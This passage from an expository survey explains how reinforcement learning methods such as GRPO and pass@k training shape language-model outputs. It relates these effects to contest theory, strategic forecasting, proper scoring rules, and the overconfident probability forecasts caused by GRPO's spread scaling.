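The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one model straight from a pre-training checkpoint, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first learned to imitate worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The paper suggests that imitation had already supplied the solution paths that reinforcement learning would otherwise have discovered.

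The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks in which a model searches for information. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in two attempts was higher than its starting model's best in sixteen. But sixteen attempts are few, and Yue and colleagues' curves often crossed only after more attempts than that. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found no expansion on pure mathematics but a net gain of four problems on questions that need several searches in sequence. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems led to a net loss of four. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model trained on 200 problems, and the paper attributes the gain to reweighting strategies that the model already used occasionally.

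As of late 2026, most of the evidence on mathematics still supports a weaker form of the original finding, that ordinary training mainly makes a model more reliable and only occasionally extends what it can solve. *Is it RL or Data?* interprets its own GRPO results this way. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in factual recall, where the lead of trained models shrank as k approached 256. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) adds that some gains come from finishing within the token limit. It counts a problem as newly learned only if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. This test is lenient, since a model with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts about two times in three, but the paper's subtitle still summarizes the result as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach". Results with modified training suggest that the pattern comes from current methods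 rather than a limit on reinforcement learning.

### Common right answers gain more than rare ones

For most users, only the first answer counts, but in formal mathematics a proof checker can pick out a valid proof from hundreds of attempts, so pass@k at large k has practical value. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. They sampled 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. On 200 other theorems, the training raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16 but lowered it for large k.

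To raise pass@k at large k, training has to make solutions with a probability of around 1/k more likely. If training multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.2, a theorem that the model proves in half its attempts goes from 50% to 60% at pass@1, but its pass@512 doesn't improve because success was already certain. For a theorem with a success rate of 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

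He et al. found that GRPO seldom makes rare correct answers more probable. They ranked the sampled proofs of each theorem by their probability under the starting model, then checked whether each valid proof had become more probable by the end of training. The most probable valid proofs usually had, but the least probable almost never did. This pattern, which they call rank bias, also appeared in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small network.

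Nothing in GRPO's objective favours common right answers over rare ones, so He and colleagues attribute the bias to the optimiser. A small calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities. One right answer has a probability of 30%, another has 1%, and 69 wrong answers have 1% each. Right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, so the expected reward is 0.31. The average policy-gradient update changes each score by the answer's probability times (its reward minus the expected reward). With a step size of 1, the common right answer rises to 34.6%, while the rare one drops to 0.94%, almost as low as the wrong answers at 0.93% each. The rare answer's score rises, but the common answer's score rises 30 times as much, which lowers the probability of every other answer. In a language model, answers share parameters,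 so the effect on any particular answer is harder to predict.

#### The unlikeliness reward

The proposed remedy gives a valid proof a lower reward the more probable it is relative to the rest of its group. A wrong proof still earns 0. Among 32 attempts, the most probable earns about 0.75 if it is valid and the least probable about 1. The program leaves out groups in which the proofs are all valid or all wrong. This is meant to ensure that correctness determines the direction of each update, but it does not always work. If 31 of 32 proofs are valid, the mean reward is about 0.84, and the most probable valid proofs receive a negative advantage because they earn less than the mean.

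Taking more update steps on each batch also helped. The first steps push common proofs to the clipping limit, so later steps act mostly on rare ones. Each extra pass took about 70 seconds per batch, on top of the 120 seconds needed to generate and check the proofs.

During one pass through the 9,600 theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707 with 32 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, GRPO with two passes per batch 8,008, and the unlikeliness reward 8,023. Combining the unlikeliness reward with two passes per batch gave 8,065. On the held-out theorems, pass@k improved substantially at large k but fell slightly at k = 1 and 2. These variants also used a KL penalty five times as strong, but a run with only the stronger penalty stopped the decline and brought little improvement, so the penalty does not explain the gain.

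In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the combined method raised pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8% on the held-out theorems. On the standard miniF2F benchmark, the score rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%, slightly below the 51.2% of DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover. The method clearly helps on theorems like those in training, but there is much less evidence that it helps on other kinds of theorems.

### Training for the best of several attempts

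Instead of adjusting the reward for single answers, training can maximise pass@k directly, which suits the same purpose as a contest held to find one best entry. If the success rate on a prompt is p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

For k = 8, the weight on ∇p is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% and 0.06 at 50%. The policy therefore stops improving on a problem once it reliably solves it within k attempts. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of a 50% success rate and k = 10, where all 10 attempts fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets.

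The success rate is unknown in practice, so the update has to come from the group. Walder and Karkhanis, in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), estimate the gradient from G sampled answers, with G at least k. One can picture every possible set of k answers from the group and count a set as successful if it contains a right answer. Each answer's credit is the share of successful sets among those that include it. A right answer always has a credit of 1. If c answers are right, a wrong answer has a credit of

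$$1 - \binom{G-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{G-1}{k-1}$$

Summing the answers' log-probability gradients, each weighted by the answer's credit times k/G, gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@k. The gap between the credit for right and wrong answers drives learning, and is shown here for groups of eight and k = 4.

| Right answers out of eight | Credit of a wrong answer | Gap to a right answer |
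|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 1.00 | 0 |

In ordinary training, the gap is 1 in every row. In pass@k training, a group with five or more right answers provides no training signal, because any four answers must include a right one. A group with no right answers provides none either, because all its credits are zero, so the policy still cannot learn from problems it never solves.

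A wrong answer gets credit merely for appearing in a set with a right one, which *RSPO* calls hitchhiking. For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected best reward among k answers. A mediocre answer can also get credit there for appearing with an excellent one. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make max@k training more stable.

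#### Variety and its price

On any single problem with right-or-wrong rewards, pass@k and pass@1 updates point the same way, since both measures rise with the probability that an attempt is correct. Variety helps when the policy cannot tell which approach a problem needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of a set of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the problems look alike. To maximise pass@1, the policy should always use A, which solves 60% however many attempts it gets. To maximise pass@2, it should use A 60% of the time and B 40%. Two attempts then solve 76% of the problems, but a single attempt solves only 52%. Pass@2 rewards this mix without a separate diversity bonus, because a second attempt with the same method solves no additional problems.

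*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies another drawback: pass@k training, like spread scaling, can raise success rates on some prompts while lowering them on others. Unlike spread scaling, it gives extra weight only to hard prompts. Suppose one prompt's success rate rises from 5% to 7% while another's falls from 50% to 40%. The average pass@8 rises by 4.5 points, but the average pass@1 falls by four. *POPE* (2026) tried pass@k training to address the opposite concern, that ordinary training perfects performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether users have a checker that can find the right answer among k samples.

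### Long wrong answers

The original form of GRPO also averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over the group, so each token in an answer of T tokens has a weight of A/T, where A is the answer's advantage. In the example with two right answers out of eight, A is +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
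|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token of the short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a length bias, because training favours shorter answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong. The division also invalidates the proof that a baseline is harmless, because the baseline's effect now depends on the length of the answer. On average, the policy behaves as if its reward were (r − b)/T, where b is the baseline. The policy can therefore bring the reward for a wrong answer closer to zero by making the answer longer.

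Dr. GRPO divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum length allowed, so that all tokens with the same advantage count equally. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, where Dr. GRPO led to shorter wrong answers, answers became longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept getting longer with GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. A Llama model showed the same difference in length, though that run also dropped spread scaling.

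The bias cannot fully explain why reasoning models write so much. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its starting model on 500 MATH problems. The average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, and the average right answer from 621 to 4,965. Both became about eight times as long, although dividing by length should have made right answers shorter. Long reasoning may help on hard problems, or a habit that starts in wrong answers may spread to right ones.

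Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute this explanation because a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so its total penalty need not shrink. They argue instead that a negative advantage makes every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the end marker, so the model learns to keep writing. In a group with both right and wrong answers, however, training also makes the end markers of the right answers more likely, and their argument alone doesn't show which effect is larger. Their main experiment used PPO to train a model on four problems that it never solved, and its answers grew longer as the training loss fell. GRPO would have given every answer to those problems an advantage of zero, because all the answers in each group would have received the same reward.

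*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the length division in all five open-source PPO programs it examined, so the division did not originate with group comparison. Removing it does not always shorten answers. DAPO gives every token in a batch equal weight, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found that its answers were longer than GRPO's. DAPO differs from GRPO in other ways too, but equal weighting increases the influence of long right answers as well as long wrong ones, so its effect on length depends partly on whether a model's long answers tend to be right or wrong.

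## Risk-taking and honest forecasts in competitions

Under pass@k, only the best of several answers counts, so a policy gains from varying its attempts. People who compete for a single prize have a similar reason to take risks. Suppose four contestants can each score 9 for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 18, which also averages 9. If all four play safe, they tie, and each has a 25% chance of the prize. A contestant who switches to the gamble wins half the time, because 18 beats the other three scores. The other half of the time the contestant scores 0, which is no worse than narrowly missing the prize.

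Changing the number of prizes can reverse this. If the organiser gives equal prizes to the top three, each contestant has a 75% chance of winning one when everyone plays safe, but a contestant who gambles alone has only a 50% chance.

Contestants who are behind also want more risk, while leaders want less. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, trace this result to a 1986 paper by Bronars. Suppose one contestant trails another by 2 points and the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of 2. The trailing contestant wins 16% of the time, and doubling the standard deviation raises this to 31%.

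### Risk in place of effort

In the Lazear–Rosen model, contestants choose only how hard to work. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) also lets them choose how widely their output varies, and the only equilibrium in that model has excessive risk and little effort.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto describe a two-stage contest in which the contestants choose their risk, see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. Suppose each worker in the earlier example, with a prize gap of 10 and an effort cost of e²/2, can choose individual luck with a variance of 2 or 8. If both choose 2, their luck varies as much as in that example, and each makes an effort of about 2 at a cost of 2. If both choose 8, effort falls to about 1 and its cost to 0.5. Each worker wins half the time in either case, so both are better off with the higher risk, but the employer gets half as much effort for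 the same prizes.

Unlike the fruit pickers who held back, these workers don't need a tacit agreement to reduce their effort. If only one of them chooses the higher variance, both efforts still fall to about 1.3, so each gains from taking more risk whatever the other does. Without a limit on the variance, effort would fall towards zero no matter how large the prize gap is.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the most moderate output. Unusually high and unusually low outputs then both lose, so extra risk no longer helps, and the equilibrium can combine low risk with high effort. He suggests this could explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity. The danger of excessive risk might also help explain why companies tie executives' pay to relative performance less often than they should in theory.

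Overconfidence can prevent the collapse in effort. Suppose both workers wrongly believe that they are 2 units better than the other. Each then expects to win 84% of the time if both choose low risk, but only 69% if both choose high risk. With a prize gap of 10, each believes that high risk would reduce their expected prize by 1.5, which outweighs the saving in effort of about 0.3. Both therefore choose low risk and exert effort of about 1.2, more than the 1.0 that accurate beliefs would produce. Jacober and Santos-Pinto prove a similar result for a different cost function. Workers who overrate themselves only slightly still choose high risk, while those who overrate themselves greatly choose low risk but work less than people with accurate beliefs.

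### Prizes, contestants and the spread of results

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) asked in *Winning ways* how a contest's design affects the risks people take. Their contestants all have the same average performance, but each can choose any distribution of results with that average, as long as no result is below zero. A contestant can hedge every bet, take an even gamble or bet on a long shot.

In equilibrium, a contestant's expected prize rises in a straight line with performance. If it rose faster at the top than at the bottom, contestants could gain by swapping a middling result for a gamble between a low one and a high one. As more of them did so, high results would become common and would no longer win so often, which would remove the gain. For a single prize and n contestants with average performance μ, this condition gives the result

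$$Q(p) = n\mu\,p^{\,n-1}$$

where p is the probability of a result below Q(p). With two contestants, every result from zero to twice the average is equally likely. With more contestants, most results are poor and a few are very high, as shown here for an average of 9.

| Contestants for one prize | Median result | Highest possible result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 5.2 |
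| 4 | 4.5 | 36 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 90 | 18.6 |

Adding contestants without adding prizes always spreads the results more widely. If there are only two levels of prize, it also makes the results more positively skewed, with a longer upper tail. For a fixed number of contestants, a single prize for first place produces the widest spread and the most positive skew. Equal prizes for everyone except the last-place contestant produce the narrowest spread and the most negative skew, so contestants mostly score a little above average and occasionally do very badly.

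Making prizes more equal can increase risk-taking, because only the amounts above the lowest prize affect behaviour. For example, if the prizes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, moving 0.75 from the highest to the lowest changes them to 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. Third place now pays only 0.25 more than last place, so contestants have less to lose from a bad result and take more risk. Penalising only the last contestant reduces the spread of results, but extending the penalty to more of the low ranks increases it again.

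Fang and colleagues also let contestants choose their average performance through effort. Effort does not collapse as it does in Hvide's model. With two contestants, a prize gap of 10 and an effort cost of e²/2, effort is about 2.2. The contestants choose effort before risk and cannot see each other's effort, so nobody can use a risky strategy to persuade a rival to work less. Effort depends only on how far the average prize exceeds the lowest, so making prizes more unequal changes how much risk contestants take but not their effort. Whether a prize for rank undermines effort therefore depends on when contestants commit to their risks and what their rivals can see.

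#### When an organiser wants risk

The extra spread is useful when the organiser needs only one good entry, as in a design competition or a research race. Suppose two contestants compete for one prize and each averages 9. The better of their two results averages 12. Adding two more contestants who behave the same way would raise that average to 14.4 through the extra attempts alone. But everyone takes more risk when there are four contestants, which raises it to 20.6. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that organisers of research contests could gain by subsidising entry.

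In other settings, every result counts and bad ones do disproportionate harm. Risk-averse clients of an investment fund gain nothing when a rival fund has a very good year, but they bear the losses when their own manager's gamble fails. According to Fang and colleagues' analysis, fewer contestants and a less top-heavy reward are better in such settings.

### Evidence on risk-taking

Fang and colleagues tested their predictions on 336 students at Wuhan University in 2023. Each student built a distribution of results by placing 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. The average score could not exceed 9. The computer then drew a score from each distribution and awarded the prizes by rank. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups and received the money for one randomly chosen round. Because the experiment recorded the whole distribution, it measured the risk students chose,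 not just the scores they drew.

| Prizes, lowest to highest | Spread predicted | Spread observed | Skew predicted | Skew observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
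| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

The spread is the average standard deviation of the students' distributions. In the five contests with four contestants, spread and skew both fell in the predicted order as the prizes became less top-heavy, although two of the four steps were too small to distinguish from chance. Going from two contestants to four with a single top prize raised the spread from 6.2 to 9.2 and turned the skew positive.

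Merging three two-person contests into a six-person contest with three winners did not widen the spread as predicted. The spread was slightly narrower, but the difference was not significant. Students also took less risk than predicted in the most top-heavy contests. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the main effects better than their size. It also cannot show how people trade risk against effort, because the students could not raise their average above 9.

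#### The effect of seeing rivals

Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, compared competitive pay with ordinary pay. In the experiment, 400 students at Florida State University guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. They could turn over 5 to 15 cards before each guess, and up to 100 cards in each block of guesses. Turning over fewer cards allowed more guesses but made each one less certain, so the number of guesses measured risk-taking. A student's score was the number of right guesses minus wrong ones.

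Ordinary pay was $1.50 per point. Under competitive pay, the best of five students earned $2.50 per point, the worst earned $0.50, and the other three earned $1.50. After the first block, some students learned the other four group members' scores, how many cards they had turned over, or both. The rest saw only their own results.

Competitive pay had no robust effect on average risk-taking. Among students who learned nothing about the others, it was associated with less risk: about 1.15 fewer guesses out of roughly 13 in the second block, significant only at the 10% level. Among those who did learn about the others, it was associated with about one more guess, significant at the 5% level. Both estimates control for each student's risk-taking and luck in the first block. When students saw only the others' scores, those under competitive pay took more risk the further they were behind the leader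 and the further they were ahead of the student in last place.

The card task does not fully separate gambling for rank from maximizing expected score, because turning over only five cards was the riskiest strategy and also gave the highest expected score. Theory therefore predicted that everyone would choose it under either kind of pay. The average student turned over about seven cards and bet against the visible majority in a fifth of the guesses where there was one. Still, the result counts against the general claim that competition makes people take more risk, and it suggests that what they know about their rivals matters.

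#### Fund managers

Fund managers compete for rank partly because investors choose funds by their past relative performance (Eriksen and Kvaloy, 2012). Brookins and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Brown, Harlow and Starks, which found that managers whose funds were below the industry average at mid-year then took more risk. This matches the theory that those who are behind should gamble. But Brookins and colleagues also cite a 2003 paper by Taylor with the opposite result, in which leading managers took more risk after an interim review and trailing managers took less.

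Other research links managers' risk-taking to how their rewards are structured. Fang and colleagues report that Kim (2019) found new money became less concentrated in top-ranked funds between 2000 and 2008, while funds took less risk. They also cite evidence that managers who fear losing their jobs are more cautious. Both findings fit the theory, but markets changed in many other ways during those years. Brookins and colleagues point out that field data rarely record managers' incentives, strategies and information together, and that these influence one another. The studies therefore don't settle whether competing for rank makes managers take more risk. The evidence from poultry farming is less contested. Knoeber and Thurman found that less able growers had more variable results, as the theory predicts for contestants who expect to be behind.

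### A prize for the best forecast

In a forecasting competition, a contestant can take risks by reporting a probability different from the one they believe. A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who wants the highest expected score, but not for one who wants to finish first.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of occurring, and the only rival reports 70%. The organiser awards the prize for the better Brier score and breaks ties with a coin toss. An honest report of 70% ties whatever happens, so it wins half the time. A report of 71% wins if the event occurs, a 70% chance by the forecaster's estimate. A report of 69% wins only if the event does not occur, a 30% chance. Moving from 70% to 71% worsens the expected Brier score by just 0.0001 but raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

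If the rival shares this belief and reasons in the same way, each wants to report slightly more than the other, until both report 100%. A lower report would then win only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for a tie, so neither forecaster wants to move back towards an honest forecast.

The best report does not always become more extreme as the number of rivals grows. If ten forecasters all report 100% for an event with a 70% chance of occurring, each has a 10% chance of the prize, but one who drops to 99% wins the 30% of the time that the event does not occur. The advantage comes from reporting something different from the others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a similar example for quantities in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. Three people forecast a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest wins. If all report the honest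 average of 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but one who reports 0.49 wins almost half the time.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled competition between two forecasters. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise the model, each forecaster values both a proper score and a bonus for beating the other. Forecasters typically report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs, and the more weight they give the bonus, the more reason they have to exaggerate.

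This also happens in practice. Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, runs an annual contest to forecast the American college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The effort he spent predicting other forecasters did nothing to improve his forecast of the games.

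Exaggerated reports can benefit the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average is more accurate when forecasts are strategic than when they are honest. A plausible reason is that honest forecasters all rely on the same public information, so their average gives too little weight to their private information. However, better methods of combining forecasts can correct for this, and they work best with honest reports.

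### A lottery that restores honest reporting

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. Such a rule has only a few possible winners, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some reports must produce the same result as others. Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner by a weighted lottery, called the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF).

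For one event, the organiser gives each forecaster a score R between 0 and 1 under a proper scoring rule, for example one minus the Brier score. The organiser then compares each score with the average of the other forecasters' scores and uses the difference to adjust an equal share of the lottery. With n forecasters, the chance that forecaster i wins is

$$f_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

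These chances are never negative because no two scores differ by more than 1, and they add up to 1 because the differences cancel. The organiser then uses these chances to draw the winner at random.

The forecaster's own report affects only R, so the forecaster has the best chance of winning when the expected value of R is highest. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report achieves this. Like the RLOO baseline, the others' average changes the forecaster's chances but not which report is best, even if the others know more about the event. In the earlier example, an honest report of 70% still wins half the time, but a report of 100% now wins 54.5% of the time if the event occurs and 24.5% if it doesn't. That gives the forecaster a 45.5% chance overall, so exaggerating no longer helps. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because the only outcomes are winning and losing, and everyone prefers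 a higher chance of winning.

Subtraction is essential here. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also make the chances add up to one, but Witkowski and colleagues show that this kind of division biases forecasts towards the less likely outcome. The sum depends on whether the event occurs, so a point of score is worth more under one outcome than under the other. In the same example, the best report would be about 62% instead of 70%.

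#### What the lottery gives up

The best forecaster is more likely to win than anyone else, but often only slightly. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and two forecasters report 70% and 50%, the better forecaster wins the lottery 52% of the time. Giving the prize to the forecaster with the higher score would pick the better one 70% of the time, if both still reported the same probabilities. With n entrants, the formula never gives anyone more than a 2/n chance of winning, so even a perfect forecaster in a competition of 100 has at most a 2% chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no honest mechanism that treats forecasters alike, responds smoothly to their reports and always favours the more accurate one can improve on ELF.

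With many events, the organiser can do better by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The probability that this method, called I-ELF, picks the best forecaster approaches one as the number of independent events grows, but it may need a great many events to pick reliably. If the two forecasters above face 100 independent events of the same kind, the better one wins about 66% of the time, rising to about 90% with 1,000 events. If reports were honest, comparing total scores would pick the better forecaster about 98% of the time after 100 events.

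I-ELF also requires forecasters to believe that the events are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one would not change their forecasts for the others. Results in different states on one election night would not meet this condition. ELF can handle related events by averaging each forecaster's chances over them, but then the 2/n limit applies however many events there are. Neither version can use the log score, because it has no lower limit.

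### Scoring on forecasting platforms

Real forecasting platforms have other faults besides rewarding rank. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. They prove that the scoring rule then used by the first two was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could improve their expected score by reporting a much higher probability than they believed. Good Judgment also recruited its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% on its open site, and Metaculus tournaments paid money to the top few, so both gave forecasters a further reason to aim for a high rank.

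Even a proper scoring rule can distort which questions people answer. If a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier score, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. On a question with a 30% chance, the expected score is 0.21 even for a forecaster who knows that chance, so answering makes the average worse. Measuring each forecaster against the crowd does not solve this. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, reporting 0% improves on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so even this perfect forecast would lower their average margin.

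Adding up scores instead of averaging them encourages people to answer every question, including those they know nothing about. Suppose two forecasters report 40% and 80%. Their squared errors average 0.20 if the event occurs and 0.40 if it does not. Someone who reports the mean of 60% has an error of 0.16 or 0.36, which is 0.04 lower in either case. A forecaster can therefore earn points by copying the crowd, without knowing anything about the question. One forecaster in the Metaculus top 50 estimated that copying could take a new user into the top 100 within a few months. Copied forecasts also make the crowd forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy rarely come back to update.

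Comparing forecasters with one another also discourages them from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be one reason most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had no written explanation. A forecaster could even enter bad forecasts from extra accounts to make their main account look better by comparison, much as workers in a tournament gain by damaging a rival's output.

Spreading false information is another way to mislead rivals. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider it an urgent problem in forecasting competitions, but they cite a case from PredictIt, a political betting market. In 2017, a little-known organisation published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's sitting senator. The price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to 63 before closing at 70. The organisation denied it had meant to move the market, and a political scientist who looked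 into the case thought fooling the press was the more likely motive.

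## Overconfident probability forecasts after training

GRPO can train a language model to make overconfident probability forecasts, much as competing to be the best forecaster gives people reason to exaggerate. This can happen even when the reward is a proper scoring rule, under which honest forecasts earn the most on average. Bereket and Leskovec traced the problem to spread scaling. If each prompt has a fixed right answer, dividing by the spread changes only how much the prompt counts, but if a prompt asks for the probability of an uncertain event, it also changes which forecast training favours.

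### A simulated task and a genetic one

Bereket and Leskovec first simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. They drew each category's probability of a yes answer at random between 0 and 1, then drew each question's answer with that probability. The policy was much simpler than a language model, with one adjustable parameter in each category for each possible forecast from 1% to 99%. The reward was the log score.

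GRPO pushed the forecasts to 99% for categories with a rate above one half and to 1% for those below. If the rates are spread evenly, those above one half average 75%, so a forecast of 99% is 24 points too high on average. This agrees with the measured ECE of 0.239.

| Method | ECE, simulated task | ECE, genetic task | AUC, simulated task | AUC, genetic task | Accuracy, simulated task | Accuracy, genetic task |
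|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without spread scaling | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Raising a forecast from 70% to 99% leaves it on the same side, so a team that tracked only accuracy would not notice the overconfidence. The AUC fell because the policy ended up using only two forecast values, which no longer distinguished a category with a 60% rate from one with a 95% rate.

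Clipping did not cause the overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec tried one and ten updates per batch, with clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.001. GRPO's expected calibration error was 0.239 every time, and no other method's error exceeded 0.008.

The second task used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from a laboratory experiment in which biologists used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Bereket and Leskovec grouped these changes into 50 patterns of activity and described each by 15 marker genes. The model received a pattern's marker genes and the name of one gene, and had to output a probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down this gene would strongly affect the pattern. It trained for 16 passes over the data with four forecasts per question, and the test used genes absent from training.

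GRPO again produced extreme forecasts and had an ECE of 0.292, while the other three methods had an ECE of 0.04 or less. For those three, Bereket and Leskovec used the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was step 180 each time. They also used step 180 for GRPO to see what it converged to, although its validation reward had started to fall early in training. Stopping GRPO earlier would probably have given a lower ECE.

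The other methods were well calibrated, but on data that Bereket and Leskovec had balanced so that half the examples had a strong effect. Strong effects are rare in nature, so the trained models' probabilities would be much too high for genes picked at random.

### How scaling shrinks the penalty for a miss

All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of occurring, and a group is split evenly between forecasts of 70% and 90%. If the event occurs, their log scores are −0.357 and −0.105, so the 90% forecast is 0.126 above the group mean. If it does not occur, the scores are −1.204 and −2.303, and the 90% forecast is 0.549 below the mean. Its expected advantage under mean-centring is

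$$0.7 \times 0.126 \;-\; 0.3 \times 0.549 \;=\; -0.077$$

Mean-centring therefore makes the exaggerated forecast less likely. But the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.126 if the event occurs and 0.549 if it does not. After spread scaling, the 90% forecast has an advantage of +1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its expected advantage is

$$0.7 \times 1 \;-\; 0.3 \times 1 \;=\; +0.4$$

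The heavy penalty for a confident miss now counts no more than the small gain from a confident hit. When a group contains only two distinct forecasts, as any group of two differing forecasts does, all that matters is which one scored better. The higher forecast wins whenever the event occurs. If the event is more likely than not, training favours the higher forecast however extreme it is, so it would favour 99% over 70%. An uneven split of answers between the two forecasts changes the size of the expected advantage but not its sign.

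With more than two distinct forecasts, the distances between scores affect the advantages again, but only relative to the other distances under the same outcome. The table shows the advantages for four forecasts, of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, when the event still has a 70% chance.

| Forecast | Scaled advantage if the event occurs | Scaled advantage if it does not | Average without scaling | Average with scaling |
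|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.40 | +1.14 | +0.029 | −0.64 |
| 70% | −0.38 | +0.58 | +0.051 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.50 | −0.19 | +0.023 | +0.29 |
| 90% | +1.28 | −1.53 | −0.103 | +0.44 |

The honest forecast has the highest average advantage without scaling, but with scaling its average is negative and the 90% forecast has the highest. The 90% forecast still loses slightly more in a miss than it gains in a hit, but without scaling it would lose four times as much.

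Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the expected scaled advantage of any forecast q. Leaving out the small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[A(q)] \;\approx\; \frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,\bigl(r(q,1)-\mu_1\bigr) \;+\; \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,\bigl(r(q,0)-\mu_0\bigr)$$

Here p is the true probability, and r(q, 1) is the reward for forecast q if the event occurs. The mean and standard deviation of the policy's rewards in that case are μ₁ and σ₁. The terms with a 0 are the same quantities if the event does not occur. Without scaling, the weights on the two outcomes are p and 1 − p, and a proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast best. Scaling changes the weights to p/σ₁ and (1 − p)/σ₀, so the best forecast becomes

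$$\tilde p \;=\; \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

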